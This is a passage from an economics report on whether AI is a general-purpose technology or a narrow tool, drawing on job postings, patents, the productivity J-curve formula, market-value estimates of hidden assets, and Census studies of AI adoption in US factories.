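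OpenAI's data show more variety. Chatterji and colleagues classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organizations, sent about six months after each adopted ChatGPT Enterprise. The most common uses were writing, communication and combining information, followed by others such as planning, data analysis, finance and legal work. People in every broad type of job used it, and junior staff sent many more messages than senior staff. They conclude that generative AI looks like a general-purpose technology "for knowledge work". That qualification matters because a technology confined to knowledge work could be large and still miss much of the economy.

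### The job-postings test

In *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) proposed a way to judge whether a technology is general-purpose while it is still new, when managers have to decide whether to invest in it. They used online job postings, which record an employer's industry, the type of job and the skills it requires. If a technology is general-purpose, employers in many industries should ask for skills in it. They should do so for research jobs as well as routine ones, because they are inventing their own applications.

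The researchers compared a set of emerging technologies on the same measures and checked their method against the usual patent-based ones. A cluster of machine learning and related data science technologies came out as relatively likely to be general-purpose.

The test's main strength is that it compares technologies with one another. Promising technologies often attract excitement and investment, so evidence that AI has both means little until we know how it compares with its contemporaries. Research jobs are also a good sign of innovational complementarities, since a firm that only wanted to save time on existing tasks would have little reason to hire researchers. But the test can also make a technology look more general than it is, because job postings reflect what employers hope to do. Firms could hire many researchers to build applications that never become profitable, as the nuclear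 industry did.

The result also predates ChatGPT and concerns the kind of AI that firms had to build themselves. In 2019, a firm that wanted machine learning usually had to hire a specialist. It can now buy a subscription, so job postings may miss much of today's use. Even so, postings that mention AI are growing quickly. In May 2026, 7% of US postings across all sectors mentioned AI or related skills, according to Lightcast data cited by Baily and colleagues. In 2019, no industry was above 2.4% in the figures Vannuccini and Prytkova used, although the two sources may define AI skills differently. The information sector's share rose from 10% in 2021 to 31%, more than four times the average, so demand has spread but remains uneven.

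Repeating the original test on current job postings would show better than these totals whether AI is a general-purpose technology or a narrow tool. The most useful result would be the share of research job postings in industries such as chemicals, farming and construction that ask for AI skills.

### Patents by field

Patents offer a longer record of invention. In a 2020 report, *Inventing AI*, the US patent office found that the share of technology subclasses, its narrow categories of invention, containing AI patents rose from about 9% in 1976 to more than 42% in 2018. For generative AI, the World Intellectual Property Organization counted about 54,000 inventions in patent filings from 2014 to 2023, over a quarter of them in 2023 alone. Roughly 5,000 concerned the life sciences, and about as many concerned document management and publishing. Transport, security and telecommunications had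 over 2,000 each.

Patents show that people are trying AI in many fields, but not that the inventions are useful. An examiner checks mainly that an invention is new and not obvious, and most patents earn their owners little or nothing. A patent on a milking machine that uses a standard image-recognition model extends AI into another patent subclass, whether or not any farmer buys the machine.

The counts have other faults. Inventors in China filed about 70% of the generative AI inventions, and Chinese governments have long rewarded firms and universities for filing, which encourages patents of little value. Patent offices usually keep applications secret for 18 months, so most of those filed since mid-2025, when AI agents were becoming much more capable, are not yet public. The most important change may also be one that nobody patents, as with the single-story factory.

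Renewal fees would be a better guide. The owner of a US patent must pay 3.5, 7.5 and 11.5 years after it is granted to keep it in force, so continued payment suggests that the owner still values it. Many patents filed in 2023 on generative AI applications will reach the first payment around 2029. Most owners pay the first fee because it is small, and the second won't come due until the 2030s, too late to help answer the question this decade.

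### What users have invented

Baily and colleagues list many products that have followed generative AI. One was ChatGPT, which let people use a model without the programming skills it had previously required. Others include assistants built into office software, agents that make medical appointments and submit insurance claims, and tools that help robots track their location and map their surroundings.

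A general-purpose technology should lead to invention in the industries that use it, but much of this list comes from AI companies and software firms, so it is weaker evidence than its length suggests. The makers of a narrow tool would also develop assistants for programmers and office workers, to sell more of the tool. Robots are better evidence because they take AI into physical work, but firms would need to buy them in large numbers before they affected output.

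*From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes how the consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP in 2025. KPMG connected it to 200,000 pages of its own records on moving clients between software systems. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day. Rivals can buy the same assistant, but not KPMG's records or its work in choosing which documents to include.

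A survey of AI use would count KPMG the same as a firm that only uses a chatbot to correct its emails. Castellacci uses the term co-invention for a firm's novel use of technology it did not develop, a category between buying a tool and inventing one. Earlier research he cites found that truly new co-inventions are rare but the most valuable. But he reviewed 44 recent studies of firms' AI use, and only four recorded what the firms used it for.

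Castellacci argues that researchers should count individual applications instead of firms. This would directly test the two views, since the general-purpose view predicts a growing number of applications with no precedent in their industry, while the narrow view predicts the same few applications in more and more firms. The US government already publishes an inventory of its agencies' AI applications, which listed 3,611 when Castellacci examined it, but no equivalent covers private firms. The nearest substitute would be for the Census Bureau to repeat its question about business functions and report the answers separately for firms that were already using AI in 2025.

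## Why productivity can look flat while a technology spreads

KPMG will benefit for years from choosing documents for its AI assistant, as it would from a machine, but the national accounts don't record that work as an investment. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue that such uncounted work makes productivity look worse than it is while an important technology spreads, and better than it is later. The J-curve is the graph of this error, which dips and then rises. If they are right, flat TFP in the late 2020s would be compatible with large gains from AI.

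### Work that goes uncounted

Suppose a company employs 100 people, and each produces $100,000 worth of goods a year, or $10 million in total. It takes ten of them off production for two years to redesign the business around AI. The ten write software, retrain colleagues and teach customers to order online. The company now sells only $9 million worth of goods a year with the same payroll, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. But if each year's redesign work is worth the $1 million in goods given up, the company is producing $9 million in goods and $1 million in new assets a year, and its true productivity hasn't changed.

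In the third year the ten people go back to production, and the new way of working raises output to $10.5 million. Statisticians see the same 100 workers and no new equipment, so they credit the extra $500,000 to higher productivity. But that $500,000 is income from the redesign, like the income a company earns from a machine it owns. If the benefit lasts five years, the company gets a return of about 7% a year on the $2 million of output it gave up. Measured productivity is 10% too low for two years and then 5% too high for five.

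Economists call assets like the redesign intangible capital. They have no physical form, and the national accounts miss many of them.

The company in this example earned an ordinary return on an ordinary investment. A J-curve can therefore explain why gains appear late, but it doesn't show that AI makes the economy grow faster. To speed up growth, AI must also bring gains that firms don't pay for. For example, Basu and Fernald, two economists who tested a similar theory on computers, write that rivals could presumably copy the innovations that made Amazon and Walmart successful for a fraction of the development cost.

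### The formula

Brynjolfsson and colleagues express the error in TFP growth like this:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = Σ (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

The symbols have these meanings:

- I is the amount of new equipment of one type, such as computers, that firms buy in a year, and z is its price. Spending on it is therefore zI.
- Y is measured output, so zI/Y is the share of output that firms spend on this equipment.
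- λ is what a unit of the equipment is worth once it is installed, along with everything the firm has built around it. If a $1 computer is worth $3 in use, λ/z is 3, and λ/z − 1 gives $2 of hidden assets.
- Growth of capital is how fast the existing stock of the equipment is growing.
- Σ means adding up the results for every type of equipment.

The last bracket contains two errors that push measured growth in opposite directions. Hidden investment is output that statisticians don't count, so when it grows, true growth is higher than measured growth. Hidden assets are an input that statisticians don't count, so when they grow, measured TFP growth wrongly includes their contribution to output. If hidden investment and hidden assets grow at the same rate, the errors cancel.

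Suppose λ/z is 3, firms spend 1.5% of output on AI equipment, investment in it grows 40% a year and the stock grows 25%:

(3 − 1) × 1.5% × (40% − 25%) = 0.45 percentage points

The statistics would miss 0.45 points of TFP growth in that year, which is more than half of the 0.8% that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported for 2025. Now suppose the boom slows, so that investment grows 5% while the stock still grows 20%:

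(3 − 1) × 1.5% × (5% − 20%) = −0.45 percentage points

Measured TFP growth is now 0.45 percentage points too high, even though firms are still buying slightly more equipment than the year before. The error changes sign when investment grows more slowly than the capital stock.

The formula is a simplification that works badly for a brand-new technology. It assumes that hidden assets earn about as much each year as firms are investing in them. When a technology is new, the stock is tiny and earns very little, but it can grow faster than investment because it starts from almost nothing. The formula then says measured TFP growth is too high when it is really too low. A more general version, also in the 2018 paper, avoids this by giving each error its own weight:

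missed growth = (hidden investment ÷ output) × its growth − (earnings of hidden assets ÷ output) × growth of hidden assets

### Estimating hidden assets from share prices

Company accounts leave out most of these assets, but investors should be willing to pay for them. Suppose a company owns $1 billion of ordinary assets and $100 million of computers, and investors value it at $2.2 billion. If the ordinary assets are worth what they cost, the computers and whatever accompanies them must be worth $1.2 billion, so λ/z is 12. Economists call the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of its assets Tobin's q.

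Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this reasoning to American public companies from 1962 to 2017, using a regression to estimate how market value varied with each kind of asset. A dollar of total assets was associated with about one dollar of market value. A dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with about $2.70, which suggests about $1.70 of hidden assets for each dollar of research spending. The $2.70 estimate fell to about $1.75 when they also counted accumulated spending on sales and administration, some of which pays for training and reorganization.

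Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no comparable data on each company's computers and software, so they relied on earlier studies. One of these, by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang in 2002, estimated that a dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, with a 95% range of roughly $4 to $20. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used 10 for their main results. By the formula, a value of 4 would cut the missed growth to a third, since it implies $3 of hidden assets per dollar of computers instead of $9.

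Other advantages can also look like hidden investment in the regression. A company that buys many computers may also have a famous brand, valuable patents or weak competitors. These raise its market value, and the regression may attribute that increase to the computers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they are not testing whether hidden assets cause high market values, and their model assumes perfect competition, which rules out lasting monopoly profits. That assumption is doubtful for AI, since a few very large companies control much of the data and computing power.

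### What the method found for computers and software

Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised their paper in January 2020 and lowered their estimates considerably:

| | October 2018 draft | January 2020 revision |
|---|---|---|
| TFP level above the official figure, end of 2004 | 15.9% | 11.3% |
| TFP level above the official figure, end of 2017 | 22% | 15.9% |
| Part due to software, start of 2017 | 18.2% | 12.4% |
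| Part due to computer hardware, end of 2016 | 4.4% | 3.2% |
| Adjusted TFP growth per year, 1995–2004 (official: 1.63%) | 2.53% | 2.20% |
| Adjusted TFP growth per year, 2005–2017 (official: 0.40%) | 0.85% | 0.71% |

Both versions of *The Productivity J-Curve* give the figure 15.9%, but for different years, so it is easy to misquote. The journal version (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) gives it for the end of 2017.

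Both versions use 10 for the value of λ/z, so new evidence about computers did not cause the reduction. Most of it probably came from changes in the accounting. The revision adds hidden investment to total output and uses this formula:

true TFP growth = (1 − h) × measured TFP growth + h × (growth of investment − growth of all capital)

Here h is hidden investment as a share of all output, counted and uncounted. The revision also assumes that hidden assets grow at the same rate as ordinary capital, because nobody measures their growth directly. This may be reasonable for an established technology, but it would exaggerate AI's effect. In the first example above, hidden investment is 3% of measured output, so h is 3 ÷ 103, or 2.9%. If measured TFP grows 0.8% and all capital grows 2.7%, as in 2025, the formula gives:

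(0.971 × 0.8) + (0.029 × (40 − 2.7)) = 1.9%

The statistics would then understate growth by 1.1 points instead of 0.45. In the second example, where investment grows only 5%, true TFP growth is 0.84%, almost exactly the measured rate. The later period in which productivity looks too high nearly disappears because the formula assumes that AI's hidden assets grow only 2.7% a year. Anyone applying the method to AI should therefore estimate the growth of its hidden assets separately.

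The revised estimates differ for research spending, hardware and software. Research spending creates large hidden assets, but it has grown steadily for decades, so the two errors nearly cancel and adjusted TFP is 1.6% below the official figure. Hardware investment slowed after the dot-com crash of 2000, and official TFP growth was too high in parts of the following years, as the theory predicts. Software investment kept growing faster than other investment. The software error in TFP growth was largest in the late 1990s, when the official rate was too low by about 1.25 percentage points a year. The resulting gap between official and adjusted TFP was still widening in 2017, more than twenty years after it opened.

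Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that hidden investment could not explain why TFP growth slowed after 2004. Official TFP growth fell by 1.23 points a year between the two periods in the table, and adjusted growth fell by 1.49. Official statistics missed some of firms' investment in both periods, but the effect on growth was larger during the boom. Syverson (2022) noted in slides for a talk, *The Productivity J-Curve*, that labor productivity growth had slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries.

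The earlier *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) reached a similar conclusion, but estimated hidden investment with a model of how firms use computers rather than from share prices. Counting this investment made US productivity growth look faster in 1995–2000 and less impressive after 2000. They also found that hidden investment had been sluggish since 2000 and warned that this could hurt later growth. Their central forecast for labor productivity growth was 2.25% a year, but actual growth from 2005 to 2022 was about 1.5%.

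### Could hidden AI investment explain the slowdown in 2017?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a separate, rougher calculation for AI. US GDP grew 2.72% a year from 2000 to 2007 and 2.17% from 2010 to 2017, a difference of 0.55 points. In 2017, when GDP was $19.5 trillion, 0.55% came to $107 billion. Companies had invested an estimated $26 billion to $39 billion in AI in 2016, so hidden investment would have needed to be this many times as large:

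107 ÷ 39 = 2.7

107 ÷ 26 = 4.1

They considered such ratios plausible because the studies of computers implied about $11 of hidden assets per dollar spent. But they added that AI investment had been much smaller a few years earlier and probably explained little of the slowdown before 2017.

The calculation is too generous to AI even for 2017, because it compares a level of investment with a rate of growth. If firms had made $107 billion of hidden investment every year, measured GDP would have been 0.55% too low every year, but its growth rate would have been correct. For measured growth to be 0.55 percentage points too low every year, hidden investment would have had to rise by about $107 billion each year, reaching about $750 billion after seven years. That is 19 to 29 times the measured AI investment, well above even the high estimates for computers.

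A more realistic figure for 2017 is much lower, at most about 0.2 percentage points of missed growth. Measured AI investment quadrupled between 2013 and 2016, growing about 60% a year. If hidden investment grew that fast and reached $107 billion in 2017, it rose by about $40 billion that year, or 0.2% of GDP. The revised paper's abstract describes the AI effects as "small but growing". Firms now spend far more on AI than in 2017, so the statistics could be missing much more today.

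### Share prices can be wrong

If investors are too optimistic about AI, the method will find hidden assets that don't exist. Suppose a company has $700 million of ordinary assets, $100 million of AI equipment and $200 million of genuine hidden assets. Its shares should be worth $1 billion, which gives the correct λ/z of 3. Now a wave of enthusiasm raises its market value by 30%, to $1.3 billion:

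(1,300 − 700) ÷ 100 = 6

The estimate of λ/z has doubled, although the company has built nothing new. This raises the formula's estimate of missed TFP growth from 0.45 to 1.1 percentage points. A bubble would therefore make true productivity look much better than the official figures, at the time when investors most want an explanation for disappointing results.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran their regression separately for each year, the estimated value of a dollar of research spending varied substantially and, according to the 2018 draft, moved with share prices in general. Using a fixed value of 10 for computers avoids these swings, but the formula then counts $9 of hidden assets for every dollar spent, whether or not anything useful survived. Many internet companies spent heavily on software in the late 1990s and soon went bankrupt, so some of the 1.25 points of missing growth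 estimated for those years may have been waste.

Researchers could limit the problem by estimating λ/z from share prices in several years, including years after a crash. They could also measure hidden investment directly by asking firms how many hours their staff spend on training and redesign. This would show how much firms invest, but not whether the investment produces a return.

### An excuse for every disappointment

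Total factor productivity (TFP) could stay flat early on whether AI is a general-purpose technology or a narrow tool, so the J-curve makes it easy to explain away weak productivity figures. In 2017 Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson themselves listed four possible reasons why exciting technology had come with poor productivity statistics: "false hopes", mismeasurement, redistribution, and delays in putting the technology to use. They thought delays were probably the biggest reason, according to the abstract reproduced in a blog post by the economist Brad DeLong (2017, *Should-Read*).

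Economists still disagree about whether AI has a J-curve. In February 2026 Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, wrote that it might, and added "Maybe not" (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the take-off was already visible. Supporters of the J-curve can attribute rising productivity to firms benefiting from their hidden assets, and flat productivity to firms still building them. But if the theory is right, the figures must also meet two requirements.

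### The dip has to follow the investment

Every term in the formula is multiplied by investment, so an industry that invests nothing in AI has no error due to AI. The J-curve therefore can't explain weak productivity in industries that hardly use AI, or a rise in industries that never invested in it. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the pattern of recent gains across sectors looks more like firms shedding surplus workers they had kept on during the pandemic than like a benefit from technology.

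*Information and Communications Technology as a General Purpose Technology*, by Basu and Fernald, tests this part of the theory on computers. If firms were building hidden assets, TFP growth should speed up more in industries that had invested heavily in computing and communications equipment in the past. Among industries with similar past investment, those investing most now should show slower measured TFP growth, because they are diverting people from production.

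Basu and Fernald found both effects in data on 40 American industries from 1987 to 2004. Industries that had built up more of this equipment before 2000 had larger increases in TFP growth after 2000. Once they accounted for past investment, industries that were building it up fastest after 2000 did worse on this measure. The gains also extended to industries that did not make the equipment, where TFP growth rose from 0.8% a year in 1995–2000 to 2.0% in 2000–2004.

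The J-curve model also shows why simply comparing heavy and light users of AI is a poor test. If an industry invested heavily both in the past and today, its hidden assets raise its measured TFP while its new projects lower it, so the overall effect could be positive, negative or zero. Researchers have to separate past from present investment to learn anything about the J-curve.

The British evidence was more mixed. *The Case of the Missing Productivity Growth* (Basu, Fernald and colleagues, 2004) found no relationship between TFP growth in British industries and their earlier growth in computing equipment. But in the late 1990s, British TFP grew more slowly in industries where new investment was growing quickly, as the theory predicts. The paper tentatively suggested from this that British TFP growth could speed up over the following decade. Instead, British productivity growth slowed sharply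 after the 2008 financial crisis. The forecast failed, though the crisis makes it hard to blame the theory alone.

### The rise has to follow the slowdown in investment

The second requirement is that measured TFP growth picks up once investment growth slows. An invented example shows how large the pickup might be. To leave out ordinary growth, suppose output would stay at 100 without AI. Firms begin with hidden investment worth 0.5 a year, increase it by 40% a year until year 5, and then keep it constant. Hidden assets lose 20% of their value each year and earn 30% of their value at the start of the year, which leaves a net return of 10%.

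| Year | Hidden investment | Earnings from hidden assets | Measured output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 99.50 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 99.35 |
| 5 | 1.92 | 0.86 | 98.94 |
| 6 | 1.92 | 1.26 | 99.34 |
| 7 | 1.92 | 1.59 | 99.67 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 2.22 | 100.30 |

Measured output falls by about 1% in the first five years, then grows by nearly 0.3% a year over the next five. Firms hire no extra workers, so both changes show up in TFP. If investment levels off and no rise follows, either the hidden assets never existed or they weren't worth what firms paid for them. Either way, supporters of the general-purpose view can no longer use the J-curve to explain weak productivity.

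Firms could postpone this test by continuing to increase investment, but not indefinitely. Suppose AI investment is 1.5% of output and grows 40% a year, while the economy grows 5% a year in current dollars. AI investment would reach 6% of output after five years and 27% after ten. No economy could spend that much on one technology, especially if each dollar of equipment also required $2 of hidden investment, so investment growth must slow sharply within about a decade. The test starts when AI investment begins to grow more slowly than the stock of AI equipment, a date analysts can estimate from spending data.

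Computers offer a partial precedent. As the theory requires, investment in computing equipment fell after 2000, while TFP growth in the US private economy outside farming rose from 1.4% a year in 1995–2000 to 2.2% in 2000–2004, by Basu and Fernald's figures. But Oliner and colleagues found another explanation for the gains after 2000. Industries whose profits had fallen most by 2001 tended to have the largest increases in labor productivity, which suggests that many firms were cutting costs under pressure. They also found a link between computing equipment and industry productivity in the 1990s but not after 2000.

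Oliner and colleagues measured labor productivity, while Basu and Fernald measured TFP and separated past investment from current investment, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other. But cost cutting and hidden assets could both have raised measured productivity in the same years, and the national figures don't show how much each contributed. *Productivity in the Slow Lane?*, a 2014 Boston Fed paper by Wang and Pearson, found that TFP growth sped up and then slowed in a wide range of industries.

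### What this means for AI

A narrow tool can have a J-curve too, because firms have to train people to use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that a technology is not general-purpose at a given time if investment in it creates no economically significant hidden assets. This is a sensible minimum requirement, but meeting it is only weak evidence that a technology is general-purpose. For example, the staff time needed to install a complicated accounting system can cost far more than the software itself, but accounting software is not a general-purpose technology.

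If AI is a narrow tool that mostly helps people do existing tasks more cheaply, a firm can buy a subscription and benefit quickly, without giving up much output first. Heavy users should have modest gains early on and no second rise after their investment slows. If AI is a general-purpose technology that requires firms to rebuild their operations, heavy investors should appear less productive than similar firms at first and more productive several years later. Researchers can test this sooner with data on individual factories and companies than with national statistics.

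The rise would be easier to find in industry data than in national TFP, whose yearly swings could hide an increase of 0.3 points, as in the example. If industries that produce a fifth of output made half of the hidden investment, the effect on them would be two and a half times as large as the national effect, or about 0.7 points a year. Economists could look for that difference between industries, provided they record each industry's investment before the results come in.

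## What firms spend to make AI useful

Technology companies pay for data centers, chips and models. Their customers' spending, mostly staff time, goes to training, better data, new ways of working and new products. Customers' spending is better evidence of whether AI is a general-purpose technology or a narrow tool, because technology companies build for the demand they expect and could spend heavily in either case. A firm that adopts a narrow tool trains its staff, perhaps changes a few procedures, and then mostly stops spending. If AI is a general-purpose technology, firms that adopted it years ago should still be spending heavily, because each new use requires another redesign, as factories needed when each machine got its own electric motor.

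### The data-center boom

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). In January they planned to spend about $640 billion over the year, and by October the planned total had risen to between $720 billion and $740 billion. That is nearly three times what they spent in 2024 (Chang, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, 2026).

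National statistics show the same boom. In the first official estimate for the third quarter, US business investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, and investment in software at 9.6%, according to Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026). The effect on GDP is smaller than these rates suggest because American companies import much of the hardware. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

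Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in the Federal Reserve note *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that these series measure AI imperfectly. The companies' totals include spending unrelated to AI and leave out the data centers they lease. The official figures for computers include ordinary office machines. But the increase is far too large for these flaws to explain.

The boom does little to distinguish the hypotheses because companies have overbuilt before, both for technologies that transformed the economy and for ones that didn't. In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies laid far more optical fiber than they could use. Executives repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was actually doubling about once a year. Most of the new fiber was idle when two of the biggest network owners, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002. Yet the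 internet became very useful, and the spare fiber later carried video and cloud services cheaply.

British railway shares also collapsed in the late 1840s, shortly before railways made their largest measured contribution to productivity. Orders for nuclear reactors boomed, but nuclear power stayed a narrow technology. The boom in AI investment is therefore weak evidence for the general-purpose view, and a crash would be weak evidence for the narrow view.

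An AI crash would probably leave less behind than the fiber crash did. Fiber lasts for decades, but technology companies expect their servers to last about five or six years. If demand arrived ten years late, the buildings and power connections would still be usable, but the chips would be obsolete.

### How large customers' spending should be

As a rough estimate of how much reorganization to look for, suppose American firms spent half as much on adapting to AI as the four technology companies plan to spend in 2026, or about $365 billion a year. At $50 an hour, including benefits, that would pay for 7.3 billion hours of staff time. Divided among about 160 million employees, that is roughly 45 hours each per year, more than a full working week. Half is a modest assumption, because studies of earlier computers implied a much higher ratio of hidden investment to equipment.

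Statisticians could easily find reorganization on that scale if they asked about it, but they mostly don't. Soto and colleagues compiled public data for tracking AI's economic effects, including data-center construction, equipment spending and chip production, but they list no series on what customers spend to adapt. They describe such costs as "not directly observable". The best direct evidence comes from American factories that adopted an earlier kind of AI.

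### What happened in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that factories became less productive when they adopted AI. They designed survey questions with the Census Bureau and linked the answers to the bureau's records on output, equipment and employment. One of the researchers, Erik Brynjolfsson, helped develop the J-curve.

In the main survey, plant managers reported whether they used AI in 2021 in six functions, such as quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting. They also reported any use of particular technologies, such as machine vision, in which software inspects images of products for defects. The law required plants to respond, and 68% did, for a sample of about 28,500. About 23% of plants used some AI, but on average it covered only about 8% of production.

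To compare plants, the researchers put every answer on a common scale, added the answers up, and rescaled the total into an index. One unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how far plants typically lie from the average. A second survey, covering 2017, let them follow the performance of about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2021.

| Who the researchers compared | Outcome | Difference for one standard deviation more AI |
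|---|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021 | Total factor productivity (TFP) | 1.3% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | TFP | 1.9% lower |
| Plants whose use of AI depended on having expertise | TFP | 44% lower |
| Surviving firms, 2017 to 2021 | Growth in labor productivity | 0.3% higher |

Plants that used more AI looked more productive, but output per worker was about the same once the researchers accounted for differences in size, industry, management and other technology. The heavy AI users also had more machinery. After accounting for that too, total factor productivity was 1.33% lower for each standard deviation increase in AI use.

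Struggling plants were probably not keener to try AI. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. Comparing the same firms over time, which removes any lasting difference between good and bad firms, gives a similar loss.

### Where the 44% comes from

Plants that use AI may still differ from others in ways no survey records. Economists often handle this problem with an instrumental variable, which changes how much AI a plant uses but has no other effect on its productivity. The researchers used managers' answers to a question about what had prevented or delayed the use of AI. About 12% named a lack of AI expertise, and the researchers reasoned that the other plants could adopt AI more cheaply, whether or not they were good at making things.

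The plants that did not report a lack of expertise scored 0.083 higher on the AI index. Their output per worker was about 6% lower, or 0.064 in logarithms. The method attributes that whole gap to the small difference in AI use:

−0.0639 ÷ 0.0827 = −0.77

A one-standard-deviation increase in AI has an estimated effect of about -54% on output per worker. The same method gives a fall of 44% in total factor productivity.

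Dividing by 0.083 multiplies any bias by about twelve. For example, a manager who had never considered AI would probably not list a lack of expertise as an obstacle. If such managers lowered the group's output per worker by 2% for reasons unrelated to AI, that alone would account for nearly a third of the estimate.

The researchers checked for this kind of bias in two groups where expertise made no difference to AI use: workshops that make small custom orders, and firms with only one plant. If expertise affects productivity only through AI, the gap in output per worker should disappear in these groups. It shrank to about 2% in the workshops and 1% in the single-plant firms. The smaller gaps are encouraging, but each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the original gap could still be there.

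The 44% estimate also applies to only about 3% of plants, those that used AI heavily only because they had the expertise. These plants were partly ready for AI. They were more likely than average to belong to a company with several plants and to spend heavily on cloud computing, but 60% less likely to be highly digitized. The estimate excludes companies that were sure of benefiting and would have hired the experts they needed. McElheran and colleagues do not consider the 44% representative. A loss of 1% to 2% is a much better estimate for the typical user.

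### Inventories, robots and jobs

The same method shows what changed inside the plants that adopted AI because they had the expertise. For each standard deviation increase in AI use, their stocks of half-finished goods grew by about $2.9 million more than they otherwise would have. Many American factories keep these stocks low so that defects show up quickly and goods don't sit waiting. Larger stocks suggest that the stages of production were less well coordinated. The plants also had more industrial robots and about 43% fewer workers. Annual profits fell by about $11 million, roughly what the average plant earned. These estimates have the same weakness as the 44%, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

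Most of the losses were in plants at least 25 years old. In younger plants, the estimated effect on productivity was too close to zero to tell whether AI had helped or hurt. The older plants had also abandoned some useful management practices, such as making sure production workers knew the targets and reviewed performance figures. McElheran and colleagues estimate that this explains about half of the older plants' productivity loss. The figure is uncertain, because the share was about one-third in the April version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025).

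Estimates from the panel of firms similarly imply that between 2012 and 2017 AI raised productivity in firms younger than about 13 years and lowered it in older ones. Firms trying to enter new markets or introduce new products also lost less, but a cost-cutting strategy did not reduce the losses. This fits the general-purpose view fairly well, because a technology whose main benefits come from new products is less useful to a firm that only wants to do its existing work more cheaply.

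### How much the survivors recovered

Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still operating in 2021 grew faster than similar firms. For each standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by 0.8% more over the four years, while manufacturing employment as a whole fell by 1.5%. Labor productivity grew by 0.3% more. Younger firms again did better. The estimates imply about 0.8% more productivity growth for a ten-year-old firm and 0.3% more for a 25-year-old one.

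McElheran and colleagues describe this pattern as a J-curve. So far, though, the rise is much smaller than the dip. Firms had lost about 1.9% of their productivity by 2017 and gained 0.3% by 2021:

0.3 ÷ 1.9 = 0.16

They had therefore recovered about a sixth of the loss in four years. The true recovery may be smaller, because the growth figures exclude firms that failed, and AI might have contributed to some of those failures. But plants without AI seem to have become more productive when other plants in the same company adopted it, so a company may lose less than its AI-using plants do.

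These results may not apply to generative AI. The 2021 survey came before ChatGPT, and the performance data end in 2022. The researchers also don't know the year each plant adopted AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasts. An office can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, without installing cameras or stopping a production line, so we should expect a smaller initial loss. If firms later use AI agents to run whole processes, their results could be more like those of the factories.

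### Lost output and uncounted investment

One reason productivity can fall after a firm adopts AI is that workers move from production to redesigning the business, and the statistics miss what they build. The J-curve formula corrects for this uncounted investment.

The other is lost output. If workers spend the same time waiting for stalled machines and remaking defective parts, the factory produces less and gains nothing in return. Correcting the statistics would not restore the missing output, and applying the J-curve formula would overstate productivity.

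McElheran and colleagues think the losses they found come mainly from real disruption. Their best evidence is the abandoned management practices, because a plant that drops a useful routine loses an asset that the statistics never counted. The buildup of half-finished goods also suggests disruption. Lower profits are weaker evidence, because paying people to design new systems also reduces a factory's profits that year. Most adopters probably experience both disruption and investment, because workers learn from the mistakes they make while a new system is failing.

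The J-curve is a less reassuring explanation for weak productivity when adoption causes real disruption. A firm that has built a valuable system will probably benefit later, but a firm that has only lost output may never recover it. Supporters of the general-purpose view therefore need evidence that adopters gain something useful, as well as evidence that adoption is costly.

### Whether users of generative AI are reorganizing

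Most firms seem to have changed little so far. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at American firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow. Most adopters rented AI from providers and bought little equipment of their own. The J-curve formula multiplies its estimate by the equipment a firm buys, so it would show no hidden investment at a firm that rents all its AI, even if that firm had redesigned every department.

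The executives reported that AI had made their firms more productive, mainly by helping with innovation and sales and less by cutting costs. If that is right, AI is already doing more than we would expect from a narrow tool. However, Baslandze and colleagues measured smaller gains than the executives perceived, and executives who have paid for AI have a reason to think well of it.

The Census Bureau's survey of AI use points to limited change in day-to-day operations. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* shows that firms were least likely to use AI in production, distribution and sourcing, the functions a firm would have to change to rebuild itself around AI. Two-thirds of firms using AI relied on it only to help people with their existing tasks. Among firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. In one round of the bureau's questions, only about 21% of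 firms using AI had trained their current staff for it in the previous six months.

Firms that had invested in their operations to use AI tended to perform better and were more likely to have cut jobs. The factories that adopted AI also cut jobs but became less productive. This could be because generative AI is easier to adopt, or because successful firms can better afford to invest. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't separate these explanations.

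Low spending today is only modest evidence for the narrow view, because firms usually begin with the easiest uses. Castellacci expects reorganization to cost more for more novel applications, and cites 1990s research showing that users of business computers spent more on adapting them as the applications became more complex and specific to the firm. Bresnahan's observation that AI first made money where little had to change is consistent with this. As the easy uses run out, firms should spend more per user if AI is a general-purpose technology, and stop adding uses if it is a narrow tool.

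### Which statistics could track it

No single series measures what customers spend to make AI useful, but several cover part of it.

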